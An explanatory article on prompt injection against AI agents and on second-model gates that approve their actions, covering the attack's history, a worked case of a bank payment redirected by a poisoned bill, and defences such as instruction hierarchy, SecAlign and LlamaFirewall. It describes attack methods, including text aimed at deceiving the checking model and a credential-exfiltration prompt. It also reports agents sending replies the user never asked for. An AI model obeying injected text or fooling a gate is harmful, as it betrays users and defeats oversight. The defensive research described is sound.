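# Prompt injection against AI agents whose actions a second model must approve

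## Prompt injection, and agents whose actions a second model must approve

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker with no authority over the system puts text where the model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. In a chatbot, the harm may be no more than a silly answer. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). If it follows an attacker's instruction, it can send out private files or move money.

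Many developers put a second model between the agent and its tools. This model reads each action the agent proposes and approves or blocks it. But because it also reads text, the attacker's words may influence it too. It might approve a harmful payment that it would block if the payment were described differently.

### The agent loop

An agent's input text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the agent is for, which tools it has, and what it must not do. The user's request comes next. The model reads both and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for a payment tool, an amount and an account number). The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the ordinary software around it, called the runtime, does that and adds the tool's output to the end of the text. The model then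 reads the whole text again and writes the next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

A simple errand might take three turns of the loop and a programming job several hundred. Each turn can bring in outside text, such as a web page, a file or an email. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for defences against prompt injection, treats the user, the model and the runtime as trusted and whatever the tools return as untrusted. This is because an attacker may have written the hotel review or email that the agent is reading, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone.

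David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines prompt injection by the developer's mistake of combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a solid boundary had separated the two. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model follows that instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

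### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, received a text to translate into French and obeyed an order inside the text instead. In one of them the prompt warned the model that the text might contain tricks and told it to carry on translating regardless. It obeyed the order anyway. A day after the first examples appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. Willison has since said that he named the problem and did not discover it. (A Twitter user had in fact put the same two words together that May.)

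Database programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. By April 2023, he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models worked at the time.

Academic work followed within weeks. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a November 2022 workshop paper, Perez and Ribeiro studied two attacks by malicious users on GPT-3: goal hijacking, where the model drops the developer's task for the attacker's, and prompt leaking, where it prints the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

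In all these cases the attacker types into the system directly, which is usually called direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker need not be the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in something the system will later retrieve, and an innocent user sets off the attack by asking for a summary or a search. The instructions can be on a web page, where a human visitor may not see them, in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or in a code repository from which a programming tool takes its context. A short injection can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on their own applications built on GPT-4. Those models are old now, but agents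 still read from the same kinds of sources.

Some attacks have features of both direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues listed the case of a user who copies text from an attacker's site and pastes it into a chatbot. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a more elaborate version from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee by email into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Among some routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of credentials and send the contents out. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic counts this as direct injection because the instructions came in through the user's own message. A gate that compares each action with the user's request won't catch such an attack, because the user did request the action. In indirect injection, what the agent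 is about to do differs from what the user asked for, and a gate can check for that difference.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop the safety rules that its maker built into it. Willison (2025), in a running series of posts called *Prompt injection*, distinguishes the two by whether somebody has combined trusted and untrusted text. A user who talks a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm is jailbreaking it, because no third person's text is involved and the user need not have overridden any developer's instructions. An email that gets an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger is prompt injection. He warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may well stop the napalm request but miss the email. People ask their assistants to forward sales figures all the time, so the email's wording is unobjectionable, and it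 is an attack only because of who is asking.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Some products put their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can also defeat a model that is meant to detect injections. Two standard catalogues of attacks, the 2025 OWASP list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to a vendor's page, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. A product advertised as protecting against prompt injection may therefore have a detection rate measured largely on jailbreaks, which is little evidence of how well it would protect a payment agent.

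Prompt injection was still an open problem three years after it was named. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, then OpenAI's chief information security officer, who called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in October 2025, when OpenAI launched a browser agent that was exposed to it.

### Where the gate and the input screen sit

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command. But people tire of clicking "approve" and stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Most of the proposed actions were probably fine, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does mean that many interruptions changed nothing. Developers have responded by having a model make the decision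 instead. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review.

After the agent writes a tool call, the gate decides whether the runtime may carry it out. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes the product's documentation, which describes a separate model that reviews the conversation before each action and checks whether the action matches the user's request. The model blocks actions that go beyond the task, target systems it does not recognise as trusted, or seem to have been prompted by hostile content.

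An input screen inspects a tool's output before the agent reads it, and removes or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do this. The screen has to judge text without seeing what the agent would have done with it, whereas the gate judges a specific action and can block a bad one without recognising the injection that caused it. The gate's job seems easier, provided it has enough information about the task to tell which actions are bad.

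From the start, Willison doubted the idea of using one model to check another. In his 2022 post, he argued that it is hard to write a prompt for the checker that an attacker cannot also subvert. He reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text also told the checker to report that nothing had happened, and the checker did so. This was a single demonstration using a prompted early model, so it doesn't show how often a purpose-built gate would fail in the same way, but it does show that an attacker's text can target the checker as well as the model being checked.

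### One bill, two accounts

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an electricity bill. The bill is for £84 and gives the supplier's account number, but an attacker has added a one-sentence request to send the payment to another account.

1. The agent reads the system prompt and the user's request, and calls the tool that opens the bill.
2. The input screen, if there is one, reads the bill before the agent does. It has to decide whether the extra sentence is an attack or ordinary billing text. Suppliers do change banks, and honest bills announce it in much the same words.
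3. The agent reads the bill, with the amount, the supplier's account and the extra sentence. The user never mentioned an account, so the agent must take one from the bill, and it has to decide which.
4. The agent writes a tool call to pay £84 to the account it has chosen.
5. The gate receives the user's request and the proposed call. In some designs it also receives the bill. It has to decide whether this is the payment that the user wanted.
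6. The runtime makes the payment if the gate allows it. Otherwise the agent gets a refusal.

If the agent obeys the injected sentence, it still makes the payment the user asked for, but with an argument that the attacker chose. Ma and colleagues call this parameter injection. They also sort users' requests by how much they leave open. A request may specify both the action and its details, specify the action but leave the details to a document, as with the bill, or leave even the action to the document ("do whatever this email asks"). In their tests, attacks succeeded far more often when the request left the action open than in the other two cases. Paying a bill is therefore not the most dangerous task to give an agent, but it is a typical one, because people use agents so that they don't have to copy out account numbers themselves.

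This case is also difficult for a gate, because the legitimate call and the fraudulent one differ only in the account number. A gate that receives only the request and the call can't tell which account belongs to the supplier, unless it has the supplier's account number from another source. If it also receives the bill, it can compare the numbers, but it then reads the attacker's sentence as well, which the attacker can write to deceive the gate too.

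### Three rates

Tests of agents and gates give their results as rates, which are easy to confuse with one another. In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 bills, of which 100 contain the attacker's sentence. It proposes to pay the supplier for all 900 clean bills. With the other 100, it ignores the sentence 60 times and follows it 40 times. The gate then approves or rejects each of the 1,000 proposed payments.

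| Proposed payment goes to | Payments proposed | Gate allows | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the supplier | 960 | 912 | 48 |
| the attacker | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in the action the attacker wanted. Of 100 attempts, 10 resulted in fraudulent payments, so the rate was 10%. Without the gate, it would have been 40%.

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate allows. The agent proposed 40 dangerous actions and the gate allowed 10, so the rate was 25%.

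The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, here 48 out of 960, or 5%.

The first two rates are linked. When each attempt leads to at most one dangerous proposal,

attack success rate = (share of attempts in which the agent proposes the attacker's action) × (false-negative rate),

which gives 40% × 25% = 10%. A low attack success rate can thus come from a good gate or from an agent that rarely falls for anything. Had the agent fallen for only 4 of the 100 sentences, and the gate allowed 1 of those 4 payments, the attack success rate would be 1% with exactly the same gate.

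Although the gate in the table has a false-positive rate of only 5%, 48 of the 78 payments it blocked were honest. If only 10 of the 1,000 bills contained the sentence, and the rates stayed the same, the gate would block about 50 honest payments and 3 fraudulent ones. Such a gate gives users a reason to switch it off and its developer a reason to make it more lenient, which lets more attacks through.

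An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Anthropic reports that its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, held attack success on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan to about 0.1% on single attempts, and to 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them. Real attackers can often get the feedback they need to adapt. Ma and colleagues observe that someone who redirects payments to his own account can easily count the payments that arrive, even though he cannot count his failures.

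For the same reason, both factors in the formula have to be measured on the same attacks. Someone who measures the agent on one set of injected sentences and the gate on another, then multiplies the results, is assuming that the sentences that fool the agent are no better than average at getting past the gate. But an attacker who knows about the gate will look for sentences that do both.

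## Why models follow instructions found in data

### One sequence of tokens

When the banking agent opens the electricity bill, it reads both the user's request and the attacker's sentence, and it should act only on the request. A language model has a single input, whereas a database can receive commands and data separately. The runtime keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Before every step, ordinary software joins the messages into one string, adds a marker to show each message's role, and splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so a sentence in the bill can influence the next step just as the user's request can.

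An attacker usually can't forge the markers that show where a message ends and what role it has. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO*, a paper on training models to resist injections, that a well-written library prevents text inside a message from ending that message or changing its role. An instruction injected into a bill therefore reaches the model correctly marked as tool output. But the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

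Role markers began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that early models continued whatever text they received, so a model given an arithmetic question might respond with another arithmetic question. Users got answers by writing their prompts as a dialogue between named speakers. Developers later replaced the names with formal markers inserted by software, and eventually came to rely on the markers for security as well.

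Models learn to obey instructions through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on many requests paired with good responses. In most of these examples, the good response does what the request says. Ordinary training data has a similar effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that chat logs and records of agents at work are full of system instructions that a model obeyed, so they teach models to obey text according to its role, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. But in such data, the marker and the style of writing nearly always agree. A user's message has the user marker and also reads like a request. A model can do well on these examples by relying on either cue, so they don't force it to learn the right one. The cues disagree in an injection, which reads like a request but doesn't have the user marker.

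Ye and colleagues tested whether role markers determine how a model represents text. They placed each passage of ordinary web text inside the markers for five different roles in turn and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the role from the activations. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. Next, they put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, which is roughly how an injected request reaches an agent. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four open models, it gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%, and the tool role never more than 20%.

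The probe's score also predicted whether an attack on an agent would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the injected command as least like user text, and 70% when it scored it as most like user text. Claiming in plain words that the command came from the user tended to raise the score. The system role was just as weakly tied to its marker. The probe's score for that role fell steadily with distance from the start of the text, and inserting genuine system markers further down made no difference, which may be why long system prompts become less effective.

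These experiments covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles better. A model that confuses roles also doesn't always obey injected text. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, most models followed a standard injected command in only 0–2% of runs. The researchers attribute this to the models having memorised what common attacks look like, rather than recognising where the text came from.

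### Who delegated what

Even if an agent always knew which text came from a tool, it would still have to decide which instructions in that text to follow, because sometimes it should follow them.

Suppose a user asks a programming agent to fix a bug. The project's README, a file of notes for people new to the code, gives a command for running the tests. The agent should run it, because the user wants working code and a README is where such commands are normally found. An attacker who can edit the README could replace the command with one that sends out the user's passwords. Both versions are instructions in a file and may be grammatically identical, so the agent has to judge whether the command is part of fixing the bug.

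A user who says "do what the email asks" lets the sender choose the action, and Ma and colleagues found this kind of request easiest to attack. The agent can't do the job if it ignores all instructions in emails, but obeying them all gives the sender every permission the user has. The user probably wants it to follow only some of them, such as a request for slides a colleague needs but not one for the payroll file, and hasn't said so.

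A colleague might forward an order from a real manager to pay an invoice today. The manager may well have the authority to order the payment, but the agent has only the colleague's copy of the message, which could be false, and the user may have asked only for a summary of the inbox. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The statement about approval isn't an instruction, but whether the agent should act depends on whether that statement is true.

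A filter that deleted every imperative sentence would therefore remove the test command and the colleague's request, but leave the false approval. It would also miss the attack on the electricity bill if the attacker simply stated that the supplier's account had changed. Jeong and Xing (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that false data disguised as trusted details, such as where an item came from, can misdirect agents without any injected instruction.

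Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe these cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They extend the theory from disclosures to an agent's actions. Judging an action then requires knowing who requested it, who receives the result, whose data or interests it affects, what kind of action it is, and under what authority it happens. An agent's authority is whatever the user delegated to it, so the same email can justify a reply for one user but not for another.

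The test used 4,200 pairs of work emails. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the other made an ordinary request, sometimes adding that an automatic reply would be fine. For each email, the user asked the agent either only to summarise their mail or to send replies as well. When the user had asked for replies, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, sent them in over 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should have sent none, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the others. The false claim made little difference, because the agent often overstepped the user's request without it. Some of this may be overeagerness, since the system prompt let the agent act on verifiable company policy and many of the replies would only have confirmed that a document had arrived.

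The researchers also tested two of Meta's input screens, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the emails alone. The screens scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither kind contained wording typical of attacks. Whether a reply was appropriate also depended on the user's request, so even a perfect screen could not have judged that from the email alone.

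### The instruction hierarchy of 2024

The best-known attempt to teach models which instructions to obey ranks them by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it fits the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction is misaligned, meaning that it opposes them or is unrelated to them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

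To make aligned training examples, the researchers took a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into separate instructions for the poem, the language and the length. They placed these at different ranks, then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. This taught it to follow lower-ranked instructions that add to higher-ranked ones. For misaligned examples, they trained it to answer as though it had never read the lower-ranked instruction.

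The second method needs good answers to train on, but the model may follow the injected instructions when producing them. For tasks such as summarising, the researchers added a temporary system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard answers where the injection had still worked, then removed the temporary message and trained the model on the remaining answers. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it for confusing the target model. They put the attacker's injections into search results and trained the target to answer as it would have without them.

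The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% in the main tests, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. It rose by up to 34% on attacks left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt instead worked much less well. The trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model in most tests, but it more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks.

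GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the choice of training data still matters. Wallace and colleagues define aligned instructions in a way that allows a web page to contain one, such as a line saying to click for a basketball score. In training, however, they assumed that every instruction found through browsing or tools was misaligned. A model that learned this assumption perfectly would refuse to run the README's test command. They left the problem for future work and expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

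### Later hierarchy training

OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for resolving conflicts exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

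Each role can narrow the responses that the roles above it allow, and an instruction that would leave no allowed response is dropped. This works well when a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user demands it. It is less helpful with the electricity bill. If the user asked only to pay the bill, paying the attacker's account doesn't contradict the wording of the request, so the rule alone would let the agent take the account number from the bill. Guo and colleagues separately classify tool messages as untrusted, but the agent still has to get an account number from one.

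OpenAI researchers built a training set of deliberately easy tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a password secret, so that a failure indicates poor handling of conflicting instructions rather than lack of skill. Ordinary code grades every answer. During training, an attacker model writes a lower-ranked message that conflicts with the task, tests it on the current version of the model, and revises it a limited number of times. After GPT-5-Mini was trained against these messages, its average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. People who could revise their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks.

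Mathematics and science scores hardly changed, but the trained model won 66% of chat comparisons against the older model o1, down from 71%. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and penalized the model for refusing them. Without these requests, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but the model's helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can therefore look more secure partly because it refuses more. In each training task, the higher-ranked instruction alone decides the correct answer, so marking is reliable. But this also limits the training for agents, because it makes little allowance for emails that the user wants the agent to obey.

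Other work changes the number of ranks or the source of the training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels, because earlier published recipes stopped at three or four, and counts some violations as more serious than others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the right and wrong responses, which avoids relying on another model to judge which is right. More ranks and cleaner examples help with conflicts between known roles, but an agent still has to work out how much a user meant to delegate to an email.

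### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain the model can make the source of a text more obvious to it. Hines and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, called spotlighting. It signals the source of untrusted text throughout the passage, since a single marker at the start may have little effect by the end.

Anthropic's current advice to developers, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, recommends marking outside text in several ways. Developers should put it only in tool results, state what it is and where it came from, and say in the system prompt that it can't override the user's request. They should also encode it as JSON, a standard data format in which software escapes quotation marks and other special characters. An attacker then can't close a quotation early to make the rest of the text appear to be outside the quotation.

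JSON makes the boundary around data clear to a program that reads the format, but a model still processes the words inside it, including any requests. Ye and colleagues found that user-style text kept its user-like representation even inside genuine tool markers, which is a reason for caution about relying on JSON. They measured open models rather than Claude, which Anthropic says it has trained to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. Because of that training, Claude may ignore developers' own instructions if they put them in a tool result, or flag them as an attack.

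Reminders also become less useful as models improve. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text, a method called the sandwich defence. It made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of capability. After they trained the model on conflicting instructions, such defences added less robustness and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. Marking takes little effort and is worth doing with a weak model, but it adds less to one that has already learned the distinction.

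### A separate channel for data

StruQ, a method from 2024, gives untrusted data its own message type, so the developer no longer pastes a document into the same message as the task. The library still joins the messages into one sequence before the model receives them, so StruQ also has to rely on training the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted data.

StruQ trains a model on data containing injected instructions, raising the probability of the response that answers the real task. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) report in *SecAlign* that StruQ did well against handwritten attacks, but more than 50% of attacks succeeded when a program searched for the most effective injected text. They also found that StruQ made the model somewhat less useful. They blame the training goal, which gives the model a good response to learn from but no bad response to avoid.

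Their own method, SecAlign, uses both. Suppose the task is to give a recipe for a dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by an unrelated question about the history of yoga. The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected response is an answer about yoga. Software can produce such pairs in bulk from existing sets of instructions, with no need for people to label them. The researchers then apply direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a standard way of training on pairs of responses. For an injected input x, it minimises

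loss = −log σ( β log [π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β log [π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the model makes the good response more likely than it was before training, and the bad response less likely.

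The 2024 tests used smaller models than those used later. No handwritten attack succeeded, and success rates for optimised attacks were mostly below 10%. The models seemed no less useful, but the tests of usefulness measured how well they answered instructions, whereas an agent has to choose tools and complete tasks.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports applying SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and testing the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for everyday tasks while reading text that may contain injections. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent with a long system prompt, that is often the user's request. Asked to read a landlord's notice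 and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way produced nothing.

Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the training injections at the beginning of the data. It also takes both the preferred and rejected responses from the model's own earlier outputs, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style.

| Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
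|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success on simple instructions, optimised attack | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it resists injection, because the agent does almost nothing for anyone, including an attacker. Meta-SecAlign's apparent gain in usefulness may also mislead. Without the training, the Llama model often failed to produce a tool call or kept repeating one, and the training fixed this for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Results on other models are probably a better guide to how the training affects usefulness. It reduced their AgentDojo scores slightly, for example from 89.7% to 87.6% on Qwen3.6-27B.

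The bottom row shows that a search for effective wording still beat the defence about half the time. There is also evidence of failure without such a search. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *On Task, Off Track* that most tests use injections that obviously abandon the user's task. They generated attacks whose goal was a nearly correct response, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. With three attempts per test item, success against Meta-SecAlign-70B rose from 3.2% for unrelated goals to 36.7% for incorrect but related ones. Their attack generator had a correct answer to work from, which a real attacker might lack, but the fraudulent electricity payment is the same kind of nearly correct response.

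Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that SecAlign training made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to reply to emails when the user had asked only for a summary. The trained model replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed permission and 85.1% of the others, compared with roughly half for the original. They suggest that the training may have taught the model to suppress responses to the typical form of an injection, which these emails don't have. In another test, they asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent anything it shouldn't have, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained model only 54.6%, so training a model to disregard hostile text can evidently make it less likely to report that text.

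### Whether training could be enough

The best argument for relying on training is that its known faults have so far had remedies. SecPO addresses two faults in Meta-SecAlign, which loses to the strongest adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The first is in the DPO formula, which keeps the model close to π₀(· | x), its original behaviour on injected inputs. But the original model is easy to fool on those inputs. Chen and colleagues replace this term with the original model's behaviour on the clean version of the same input. The target then becomes

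π*(response | injected input) = π₀(response | clean input),

where π* is an ideal model that behaves as though nobody had injected anything. No such model exists, but the trainers can calculate its responses because they made each injected input from a clean one.

The second fault is that Meta-SecAlign learns from weak, fixed attacks. SecPO searches for stronger ones during training, trying up to 240 candidates for each example, and trains the model on the best. SecPO's developers gave an attacker 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. At least one attempt worked on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The developers also found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks. These are their own results, and outside attackers have had almost no time to test SecPO. Even so, the difference is large, and the 27-billion-parameter model achieved it without an input screen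 or a gate.

Training also carries over to tasks it didn't include. Meta-SecAlign was trained on general questions and answers, yet it made agents harder to hijack, and Guo and colleagues' simple exercises improved resistance to realistic injections. Commercial developers now train against attacks as well. Anthropic rewards Claude for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web pages, including injections that appear urgent or official. In its browser tests, with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, without additional safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded with them. If developers keep finding stronger attacks and training on them, the remaining risk might become small enough to accept for many tasks.

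The opposing view is that training makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions but cannot guarantee that it will ignore them. Training uses a finite set of examples, and nothing in the procedure rules out obedience to text that nobody has tried. Anthropic itself says that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues add that a model which has only memorised attacks must treat anything resembling them as suspicious. If it learns to treat uploads this way because attackers often request them, it will also balk at uploads that the user wants. They would prefer the model to represent the true source of each text, and their probes could help test whether SecPO or a later method achieves this. Until someone runs that test, a low attack success rate could mean either that the model has learned to respect roles or that it has memorised more attacks.

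SecPO's target is itself a problem for delegated tasks. Its ideal model responds as if the injected instruction were absent, so someone must specify in advance which instruction is the injected one. When the user's request is "do what the email asks", removing the email's instructions removes the task. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of prompt injection, along with cases where the agent must work out for itself which text to trust. Their results are therefore good evidence about an agent that should ignore all instructions in its data, but little evidence about one that should follow some of them.

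Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can handle the delegated cases perfectly. An attacker can always supply a false detail that would, if true, justify the action, such as a manager's approval. An agent that rejects every such claim will also reject the true ones. Their argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. A human clerk with only the email couldn't tell whether it was true either, but could phone the manager to find out. Likewise, the banking agent could compare the account number on the bill with one the user saved earlier, which would settle the matter however the bill was worded.

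## How a second model decides whether an action may run

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes propose an action that an attacker chose, and the gate has to distinguish that action from legitimate ones. The gate is itself a language model, so its developer has to decide what text to give it and what kind of answer to ask for. These decisions largely determine which attacks the gate can catch.

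### What a gate reads and how it answers

In the electricity bill example, an input screen reads only the bill, while a gate may receive several kinds of text. The developer could give it the tool call alone, or add the user's request, the bill, or the agent's remarks, which might explain its choice of account. But the attacker wrote part of the bill, and may also have influenced the agent's remarks or supplied the account number in the call. The user's request is usually the only one of these texts that the attacker did not influence.

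A trained classifier is the cheapest way to get a verdict. It is a small model that developers train on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be an attack. The software blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer picks. A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that receives written rules along with the text and replies with a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing a few sentences. They can also have the model reason in writing before it answers, which takes longer and costs more.

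Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that compares each action Google Chrome's browsing agent proposes with the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Parker concedes that this gives the critic less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. A separate classifier checks the pages for injections.

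### LlamaFirewall's two checks

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from Meta with two very different checks for injection. One of them, PromptGuard 2, screens inputs with a trained classifier, which has 86 million parameters in its larger version. It scores user messages and tool outputs for explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or text that imitates role markers.

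The first PromptGuard also tried to recognise subtler attempts to change an agent's goal. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. For PromptGuard 2, Meta narrowed the target and changed the training. On a private set of English jailbreaks, the share of attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Screening a passage of 512 tokens takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, which is fast enough for a developer to screen everything. But the narrower target also explains why PromptGuard 2 did little better than guessing on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's work emails, which used ordinary language to invite the agent to overstep.

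AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, is a gate that decides whether an agent's action may run. After each step, a prompted model receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the action the agent has just chosen. The model writes an observation and a short argument, then a verdict of true or false. Agents often state their motives, for instance that they are transferring money because a website told them to, so a gate that reads their reasoning can catch this easily.

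AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool outputs, because an attacker could write an injection aimed at the gate as well as the agent. The gate can still see the attacker's claims if the agent repeats them in its reasoning. In one recorded run, a user asked an agent to shop for Halloween goods, and a search result contained a line written as if the user had changed their mind. The agent wrote that the user had changed the request, and called a tool to list some saved apartments. A gate that relied on this remark would have approved the call. Chennabasappa and colleagues tried six Llama models as the gate. All six flagged the call, since they also had the original request, though the smallest gave an irrelevant reason about product searches.

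Under its lenient instructions, AlignmentCheck should approve doubtful actions and anything related to the user's goal, even indirectly. This makes sense for an agent that takes many small steps towards a goal. But AlignmentCheck would probably also approve a payment to the attacker's account, because the user asked the agent to pay the bill.

Chennabasappa and colleagues ran both checks on recorded AgentDojo runs by ten models:

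| | No check | PromptGuard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 17.6% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.75% |
| Tasks completed | 47.7% | 47.0% | 43.1% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks, but it also prevented the agents from completing about a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. These figures come from tests with Llama 4 Maverick, a large model, as the gate. Some smaller models also blocked attacks, but they blocked so much legitimate work that the agents became far less useful.

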